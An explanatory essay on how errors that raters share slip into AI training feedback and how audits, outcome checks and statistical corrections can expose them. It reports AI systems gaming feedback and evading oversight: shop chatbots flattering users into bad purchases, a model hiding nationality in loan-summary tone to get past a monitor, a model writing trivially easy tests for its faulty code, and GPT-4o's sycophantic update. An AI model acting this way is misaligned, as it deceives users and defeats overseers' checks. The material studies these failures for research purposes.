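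Besides the shop, the researchers simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each setting, the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight other features, and only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Training worked like this:

1. A simulated user with a fixed requirement talks to two chatbots and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. For immediate feedback, a judge says which chatbot's service was more satisfactory.
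3. For hindsight feedback, the judge first learns whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons.

The simulated users, the judge and the outcomes all came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell. For the smallest chatbot, Llama-2-7B, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit dropped to −0.71, which is worse than if users had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, the benefit was still 0.12. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

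Liang and colleagues then tried two versions of a shop chatbot on 200 people. The participants read product lists with hidden features, asked about them by choosing from a menu of questions, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again, and chose whether to keep or return the item:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
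|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer using ordinary RLHF would see the first row, which shows almost no difference. Still, nobody in the study spent their own money or had to keep a television that disappointed them. The participants tested the finished chatbots, but a language model provided the feedback used to train those chatbots.

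The researchers checked that model against people by showing ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated judge. A majority vote is a sensible standard here, since the question is which service shoppers prefer. But a judge that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine.

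A judge that sees only how one purchase turned out can also miss better alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 model and said it was the only one that qualified, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The judge had learned only that the purchase met the requirement, so it had no reason to object. Training worked better when the researchers showed the judge the features of all three options, but that much information is seldom available in practice; the runner, for example, will never learn how the other plan would have gone.

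The longer the consequences last, the longer a rater has to wait to judge them. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal ones as the period they cover gets longer. Suppose each week of the runner's recovery matters 90% as much as the week before. A rater who sees only the first four weeks misses 66% of the total weight, and one who sees sixteen weeks misses 19%. Simulating the recovery avoids the wait, but its accuracy is limited by the language model's knowledge of knees.

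### The right answer by the wrong method

The main objection to training on outcomes is that it can teach methods that no careful person would approve of. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who rewards that answer encourages the pupil to do the same with 16/62 and get 1/2 instead of 8/31. The alternative is to have a judge, human or AI, reward each step that looks sound.

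In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding final answers with giving feedback on reasoning steps. Rewarding final answers was an efficient way to get more of them right, but reducing reasoning errors required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. The researchers recommended rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and steps elsewhere. Under that advice, developers would test the date program and have someone judge the knee plan.

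In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that reward models trained to judge individual steps did significantly better than ones trained to judge only results. Researchers usually attribute this to more frequent feedback. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues instead that the models did better because judging steps rules out shortcuts like the crossed-out sixes.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are more concerned with safety. They worry that future AI systems will find plans whose separate steps look harmless but which people would reject if they understood the whole. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it credits each step with everything that follows from it:

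ordinary training: reward for this step + rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + a judge's approval of where the step seems to lead

The judge in MONA may think as far ahead as they like, but their approval of an action must not depend on what happens afterward. The model then gains nothing from setting up a later trick that the judge doesn't understand.

In one experiment, a language model summarized loan applications, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed only the word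 "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same income and expenses needed "careful consideration". The monitor did not flag this, and the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality. Under MONA, the decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its faulty programs passed. With MONA, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set that the researchers had kept back.

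Farquhar and colleagues then went back to basing approval on outcomes, judging each summary by the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. Nationality was again hidden in the summaries. Their paper cites this result as evidence against hindsight feedback, naming the work of Liang and colleagues. The comparison is fair in one respect, since hindsight simulation also rewards an answer for what a simulated person does next. But Farquhar and colleagues built the loan data so that only a forbidden method could get a perfect score. In the simulated shop, honest advice got the best score, and the experiments there don't show what would happen if it hadn't.

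Judging steps can also keep a program from learning good strategies that its judges mistake for bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program that learned only moves its judges approved of would probably never have played it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think the risks of unexpected strategies are still limited.

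The usual reply to the objection is that judging each step brings back the raters' shared error. If five raters overlook 29 February when they read the whole date program, they will probably also approve the line that gives February 28 days. Running the program would expose the mistake, but under MONA the result must not affect the approval. Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this. Their method can't stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user's false belief, because that takes only one step. A model can also still gain by making the judge expect good results. They would combine their method with other ways of improving the judge.

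*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training on step rewards is guaranteed to produce the best outcome only if the steps with the highest total reward are the ones that lead to it. If the judge rewards a worse step more than a better one, the model will learn the worse step, and it may also do so if the two tie. When outcome rewards are available, developers can avoid this by adding reward when the model makes progress and subtracting it when progress is lost, so that detours earn nothing extra. These added rewards give the model feedback along the way without changing which actions are best, but they can't replace missing outcome rewards.

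Other recent comparisons don't consistently favor either side. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* says that feedback on steps can make training less stable and lead to needlessly long reasoning. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges learned to find faulty steps although their training rewarded only correct verdicts on whole solutions. The result depended on the model. A judge based on DeepSeek-R1 kept improving at both judging final answers and finding faulty steps, while a Qwen judge got better at the first but later got worse at the second.

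*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses scoring the research behind a forecast against written criteria, because a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite careful work. Trainers can then give feedback without waiting months for the outcome. They still have to check forecasts against outcomes to learn whether meeting the criteria leads to better forecasts.

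### Changes that pass every test

Suppose a programmer fixes the date-counting program by adding a list of leap years up to 2040. The fix passes every test that uses dates before 2041, but an experienced colleague would reject it at a glance. In open-source projects, people called maintainers decide which changes to accept and "merge" into the shared code.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected changes were only untidy, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem. Unlike a human programmer, the models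 had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether maintainers would merge a code change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into criteria. Ordinary tests check whether a change works. Other checks limit how much code it may alter, or confirm that the model's own tests fail on the original, faulty code. An AI model scores qualities such as readability against a maintainer's written description. A change that misses any essential criterion gets zero.

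One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. Users would have seen the same text, so a test of the output would have passed. But the change failed an essential criterion, because if somebody later redirected the warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The maintainer's objection is a prediction about future work on the code, much like the approval in MONA, and no test of the current program could have caught the problem.

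FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more essential criteria than the previous version. It puts more weight on things a good programmer would do without being told, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The best model at its release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Since the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance and didn't review each answer, part of this score depends on how an AI model interpreted what they wanted.

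Maintainers miss problems too. METR's four reviewers also looked at 47 human-written changes that the same projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, often because Cognition's checks had found subtle problems in the original. One of those problems was a security hole, which an AI agent found during an automatic audit and Cognition reported to the maintainers.

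## How can a small set of checked outcomes reveal an error that all raters share?

Developers don't need the outcome of every answer to find out whether raters share a mistake. They can check an audit sample, a set of rated items chosen at random. For the date-counting programs, an audit has four steps:

1. Draw 400 programs by lot from all those the raters have judged, however they voted.
2. Run each one on pairs of dates with known answers.
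3. Compare the results with the raters' verdicts.
4. Look for something that the wrongly judged programs have in common, such as losing 29 February.

The sample has to include programs that all five raters approved, because that is where a shared error would be. It also has to include rejected programs, which the developers must run themselves because no user will. An audit needs only a random draw and an outcome that doesn't depend on the raters, whereas the Dawid-Skene method works from agreement alone and so has to assume that raters are mostly right and err independently. An audit would also work for knee plans if the developers were willing to call 400 runners four months later.

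### Two radiologists who saw nothing

Reviewers often check only the items on which raters disagree. This is a good way to find individual mistakes, since at least one rater must be wrong, but it misses errors that raters share. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 programs, disagree about 100, and are both wrong about 60 of the other 900. A reviewer who settles all 100 disputes correctly will still miss those 60 errors.

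Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. In discrepancy analysis, they retest only the patients for whom the two tests disagree. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. Retesting can show that the new test was right when the two disagreed, but it can't reveal that both were wrong when they agreed, because those patients aren't retested. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* classifies this as verification bias, which can arise when researchers know the truth only for a selected group of patients.

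Breast cancer screening shows how many missed cases can be ones on which the raters agreed. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway's screening program for two years. Two radiologists score each mammogram separately. The result is negative if neither sees anything suspicious; otherwise, they discuss whether to recall the woman for more tests.

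Double reading helps, because for 23% of the cancers found at screening, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. But another 911 women had an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between screenings. Both radiologists had scored 735 of those women's mammograms, or 81%, as normal. Of the remaining women, 117 had not been recalled after a discussion of their mammograms, and 59 had been recalled and cleared.

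Reviewers still have a reason to start with disputes. Women the radiologists discussed but didn't recall had 3.9 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women both radiologists had scored as normal. The second group had far more interval cancers in total because it included about 437,000 women, compared with about 30,000 in the first.

The radiologists may not have overlooked all 735 cancers, because some cancers begin after the mammogram. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which specialists who knew about the cancer could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier images. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, therefore calls for a careful review of every such case. Reviewers can use the later diagnoses to choose which unanimous verdicts to re-examine, then judge whether the cancer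 could have been detected on the original mammogram.

### Sixty checks for a 5% error

If raters make a certain mistake on a share p of all items, each randomly drawn item has a chance of 1 − p of being free of it. The chance that n checked items include no case at all is therefore:

chance of missing the error = (1 − p)^n

For a 5% error and 60 items, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the developers have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Rarer errors need more checks:

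| Share of items with the error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Chance of at least one case in 400 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | almost 100% |
| 5% | 59 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 33% |

When the share p is small, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by p. The total number of rated items hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 checks work about as well for ten million answers as for ten thousand.

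If 60 checks find no errors, an error rate above 5% is unlikely, because it would probably have shown up, but a lower rate is still possible. Finding one error isn't enough to diagnose a shared mistake, because it could be a slip. The developers need several cases to notice that they all involve leap days. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of an error that occurs in 5% of cases, they need about 125 checks.

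In the earlier example where 15% of items misled most raters, a random sample of 60 items on which all five raters agreed would include an average of about five that they all got wrong.

### Kinds of answer that a random sample barely touches

Suppose 1% of requests are for programs that have to handle leap days, and raters approve a faulty program in half of those cases, so the error affects 0.5% of all requests. A random sample of 400 requests would include about four leap-day requests, and there is a 13% chance that it would include no mistaken approvals. If the developers draw 60 leap-day requests separately, they can expect to find about 30 mistaken approvals. To estimate the error rate over all requests, they then give the leap-day group its true weight of 1%.

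Sampling a kind of item separately works only if somebody already suspects that raters share an error on it. Developers still need a general random sample to find shared errors on kinds of item that nobody has thought of.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a labeling error that a common quality check would have missed. An AI model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so anyone who checked only the flagged postings would have thought it very accurate. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, which tended to pay better than those it caught. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs and might mention remote work only once. The labels therefore made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% too small, and labeling more postings would not have fixed that.

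Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged postings within each of several groups, arguing that a simple random sample contains almost no misses. That claim seems too strong. By one count, the model missed about 2,600 postings, so a random sample of 400 would have included about 29 of them, enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it well in every group.

The people who check the outcomes also shouldn't see anything that might sway them. A person's decisions about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply when they could see the salaries, although Farahat calls this evidence only suggestive. Likewise, someone auditing chatbot answers shouldn't see how the raters voted.

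Developers can check suspicious items more often and still estimate errors across all items, provided every item has some chance of being checked. If each disputed program has a 50% chance of a check and each unanimous one has a 5% chance, a mistake found among the disputed programs counts as 2 mistakes, and one found among the unanimous programs counts as 20. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting and adjusts the chances as results come in. The method doesn't assume that the AI judges are unbiased or that their errors are independent.

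They tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. It needed about 870 human labels to narrow an estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. The method also lets developers check the result after every label and stop once it is precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary margin of error.

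This method sends most checks to items whose labels are hard to predict. Programs that every rater approves will seem easy to predict until a check finds the first mistake, so how soon that happens depends largely on each item's minimum chance of being checked. If that minimum is close to zero, the method will tend to miss errors that all raters share, just as reviewing only disputes does.

### From 80% approval to 65% that work

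Once developers have found an error, they will want to know how much it distorts their figures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. With raters' verdicts in place of the predictions, their estimate of an average is:

corrected average = average rating over all items + average of (outcome − rating) over the audit sample

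The second term measures how far the ratings are off. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator", and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to many other quantities.

Suppose raters approve 80% of 10,000 programs, and the developers run 400 of them:

| | Program works | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approved | 252 (63%) | 68 (17%) |
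| Raters rejected | 8 (2%) | 72 (18%) |

A rating is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and an outcome is 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. Outcome minus rating is −1 for the 17% of programs that raters wrongly approved, +1 for the 2% they wrongly rejected, and 0 for the rest. These differences average −0.15, so the corrected share of working programs is 80% − 15%, or 65%.

With n audited items out of N, the 95% margin of error is:

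1.96 × √(variance of (outcome − rating) / n + variance of the ratings / N)

For yes-or-no verdicts, the first variance is the share of wrong verdicts minus the square of the correction, as the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also implies. Here it is 0.19 − 0.15², or 0.1675. The variance of the ratings is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The margin is therefore about 4.1 percentage points. The 400 outcomes alone would also give 65%, but with a margin of about 4.7 points.

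The 10,000 ratings add as much precision as about 120 extra checks, since matching it with outcomes alone would take roughly 520. The gain is modest because these raters are often wrong. If they had wrongly approved only 3% of programs and wrongly rejected 2%, the ratings would have cut the margin from 4.0 points to 2.3. Without any audit, the developers would have reported 80%, plus or minus 0.8 points. That estimate looks precise because the margin covers only sampling error, but it is 15 points too high.

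Very bad ratings can make the corrected estimate less precise than the outcomes alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the ratings in both terms by a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 0 removes the ratings from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, a weight of about 0.66 would reduce the margin to 3.9 points.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in the average correction. If raters wrongly approved 10% of programs and wrongly rejected another 10%, the correction would be zero, although one verdict in five would be wrong. Developers should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately. The correction also doesn't identify which of the unchecked programs are faulty. In the example, about 21% of approved programs fail, and the developers can find the remaining failures only by running the programs or by spotting what the 68 known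 failures have in common.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used to check them. If developers retrain a reward model on the 400 audited programs, they need a new sample to measure its accuracy. They also need one after training a language model against that reward model, because the language model will then write different programs and may make different mistakes.

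Researchers now often use the method to correct AI judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, uses a small set of human labels, called the "gold set", to correct AI judgments of search results. The corrected estimates therefore match what people would have said on average, including any mistake that people share. Only a measurement that doesn't depend on people's impressions, such as running the program, can correct that shared mistake.

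### Reward models that prefer the wrong program

Developers can audit a reward model the same way they would audit a group of raters. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part measures how well a reward model predicts human choices, using 16,038 comparisons that 6,120 people made on Chatbot Arena in more than 121 languages. The other part measures whether the reward model favors correct answers, using 32 responses to each of 2,555 requests that have known answers or automatic checks, in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

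Results on the two parts can differ greatly. When the researchers paired a correct answer with a wrong one, the best reward model chose the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers were programs, a reward model called InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct one only 44% of the time. Many reward models also chose worse programs when they had more to choose from.

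Frick and colleagues then tested which scores predicted the results of training. They used nine reward models to choose between answers from a small Llama model and trained a separate copy of it on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the finished models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. Four of the nine trained models scored no better than the original.

The best single predictor of these results was how often a reward model agreed with people on individual comparisons. Its agreement with people's rankings of whole chatbots had almost no predictive value. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted more than its average, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. Mathematics was the most informative of the correctness tests. Scores on an older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with the results for these nine models.

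These findings show what predicts popularity, because the final measure was again human votes. The model trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward came third of the nine, even though that reward model scored the wrong program higher more often than not. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that correctness and human preference don't always align. When they adjusted the votes for answer style, preference scores predicted the results slightly less well, while correctness scores predicted them as well as before. All of this is tentative because the study used only nine reward models and one small language model.

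Newer benchmarks are harder. RM-Bench, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes it, tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences and resist the influence of style. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 requests in six areas, most of them with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87, across 113 reward models, with how well a model picks the best of 16 answers. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Very weak reward models led to worse results, but among the decent ones a higher score made little difference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this mismatch between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained model the "proxy gap".

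Part of the answer key in RewardBench 2 also comes from agreement. For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues asked two AI models whether each answer was accurate, kept it only if the models agreed, and then spot-checked examples. If both models rated the claim that yeast produces oxygen as accurate, the key could contain that mistake. For mathematics, the researchers began with a majority vote but then checked every item by hand.

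### Four ways to act on a detected error

If the audit includes enough confident and hedged answers with known outcomes, developers can estimate how many points raters add for a confident tone (1.5 in the bread example) and subtract them from the reward. The correct answer about bread then leads by one point. Developers can also correct individual labels. *AURA* (2026) uses a small number of verified comparisons to estimate which of an AI judge's other preferences are probably wrong, although there too a human preference counts as the right answer.

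Giving some raters more weight helps only if those raters avoid the mistake. An audit would identify the one rater in five who runs every program, but if all five just read the code and make the same mistake, no set of weights will produce the right verdict.

In that case, the developers might rewrite the guideline to say "test the program on dates around 29 February". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) used reviews in this way. Seven volunteers spent about two years checking whether 400,000 scanned documents were in the right categories. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" verdict and a sample of the "yes" verdicts, partly to find where the written criteria needed changing. This was a second opinion rather than an outcome check, so it could reveal only mistakes that the project lead didn't share.

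If raters still miss the error after that, the developers can stop asking them the question and use a test instead. For example, tests can decide whether a program counts days correctly, while raters judge whether its code is easy to read. This is the best solution when a test is easy to run. For the runner's knee, this approach would mean collecting reports from many runners and training on those.

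### Learning from the patient's pain

A medical study has tried something close to that for knee arthritis. Radiologists grade the disease from 0 to 4 on X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Two radiologists who apply the scale the same way will agree, but both will miss whatever it leaves out.

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues published a study of 4,172 American patients who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, only 9% smaller. Most of the difference therefore seemed to come from something outside the knee, such as stress.

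The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 of the patients, mainly to predict how much pain each patient reported. They also had it predict the radiologists' grades and other features, to help it learn what matters medically in an X-ray. They tested it on the other 1,295 patients. Comparing patients with the same predicted pain reduced the racial gap by 43%, to 6.1 points. So the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grade had missed, and asking more radiologists for the same grade would not have revealed them.

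How much the network reduced the gap depended on whose outcomes it learned from. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, the network reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. With equally large but diverse training sets, the average was 4.9 times as much.

Still, the network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it relied on. They calculated that using its predictions instead of the grade could raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%, but they didn't test whether surgery would help those patients.

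Reported pain is a good standard here because patients know best how much their own knees hurt. But according to slides from the US National Academies, X-rays with a record of the patient's pain are much rarer than X-rays with a radiologist's reading, which every hospital stores. AI developers face a similar choice between plentiful ratings and scarce outcomes.

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

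Developers who change how they collect judgments also need to check whether the change worked. A Swedish trial tested such a change in mammogram screening, using interval cancers as the outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women who were randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them look for signs of cancer.

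The researchers then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. These are the cases that every reader missed or that no reader could have seen yet. Without them, the researchers could have counted the cancers that each method found but not calculated its sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

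| | Two radiologists | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came without more false alarms. But most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that with AI support, screening found about 340 cancers and there were about 82 interval cancers, compared with about 260 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been over 78%. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might otherwise have been found at the next screening, or never have caused any trouble.

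The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. Showing that it lowers the rate would take a larger trial, because fewer than two women in a thousand had an interval cancer.

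## How do shared errors get past outcome checks?

An interval cancer is a good check on radiologists because the tumor grows whether or not they saw it. But many of the outcomes AI developers can use depend partly on the judgments being checked, and others arrive too late or cover too few questions. An error the raters share can then pass the check, and developers may trust the mistaken judgment more because it passed.

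### The users liked it too

Developers who suspect that their raters reward flattery can't test this by releasing the model to some users and seeing how they like it. Users enjoy flattery for the same reasons raters do, so their approval is another opinion with the same bias.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

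The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded in an early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, the model had done well on most of OpenAI's sets of test requests. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users, which it later described as "the wrong call".

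The new reward and the A/B test both relied on users' approval, so the test couldn't show that approval was the wrong thing to reward. A larger test would only have measured approval more precisely. The testers' unease was also an opinion, and a company that held back every update that felt off to someone would release very few. But the testers knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy, so they weren't judging only by what they enjoyed.

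The best remedy is to measure something a model can't improve by pleasing the user. For example, developers can ask the model questions with known answers, include a user's wrong guess, and count how often the model endorses that guess, much as Shapira and colleagues did. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and said it would add one. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good.

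### Tests that reject correct programs

Flattery doesn't affect an automatic test, but the test can contain its author's mistakes. Suppose the author of the tests for the date-counting program counts both the first and the last day, and so expects 6 days from 27 February to 3 March 2024. The request didn't ask for this, yet every version that returns 5 gets a reward of 0. If two of the eight versions count both days, training will make the model more likely to do the same.

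SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, turned out to have many flaws of this kind. It gives AI models real problems that people reported in open-source Python programs, and uses hidden tests to decide whether a model has fixed them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported in 2024 that these tests were often too specific. OpenAI therefore had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

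The review missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these problems (59.4%), which is about 16% of the full set even if the other 362 had no flaws.

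Just over a third of the 138 problems had tests that required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Nearly a fifth of the problems had tests for things that weren't in the description. In one case, the description covers a single repair to a mathematics program, but the tests cover three. The original programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix. A reviewer who has seen that fix may not notice how much of the test depends on knowing it.

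Flawed tests can also reward memory instead of programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case the tests required an option called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered this option from the program's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

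Choosing problems that a strong model fails helps find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept faulty work, because models pass those. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, looked for both. It estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation to use it. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers who reviewed them judged the main problem to be that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher put this figure at 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so there may be more broken tasks among the rest.

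Developers can audit tests much as they audit raters, by having people examine random samples of passes and failures. They can also run the tests on several correct solutions by different programmers and on deliberately faulty ones. If the tests fail a correct date program that returns 5, the developers will discover that the test author counted differently. This works only if the other programmers don't share the author's assumption. For the same reason, Knight and Leveson couldn't detect mistakes that their "gold" program shared with the other 27.

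### Sicker patients with the same bills

An outcome can be measured accurately and still be the wrong one to use. American hospitals use software to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used version of this software, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically selected those in the top 3% for its program. The score was meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software had been trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

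The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that can keep people from getting care, such as transportation, work, childcare, distrust and doctors' biases. The better the software predicted costs, the more it would underestimate how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in health between patients with the same score would raise the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

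Doctors corrected very little of this, although they could also enroll patients with lower scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the program. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had randomly picked the same number of patients at each score.

The researchers saw the bias when they compared the score with a second outcome. They then trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the highest predicted costs, but 26.7% of those with the most predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a score that combined costs with health. The new score reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race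 and Algorithms*.

Even a count of chronic illnesses is imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. So the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which showed the same pattern. AI developers also have convenient substitutes for the outcomes they care about, such as how often people return to a chatbot. But people might return either because the advice worked or because it didn't and they still have the problem.

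### The plans nobody tried

Developers can run a program that the raters rejected, but they can't find out how well a knee plan works if no runner ever receives it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 knee plans and the developers follow up every plan they approve:

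| | Plan works | Plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and tried | 420 | 180 |
| Rejected and never tried | 320 (unknown to the developers) | 80 (unknown to the developers) |

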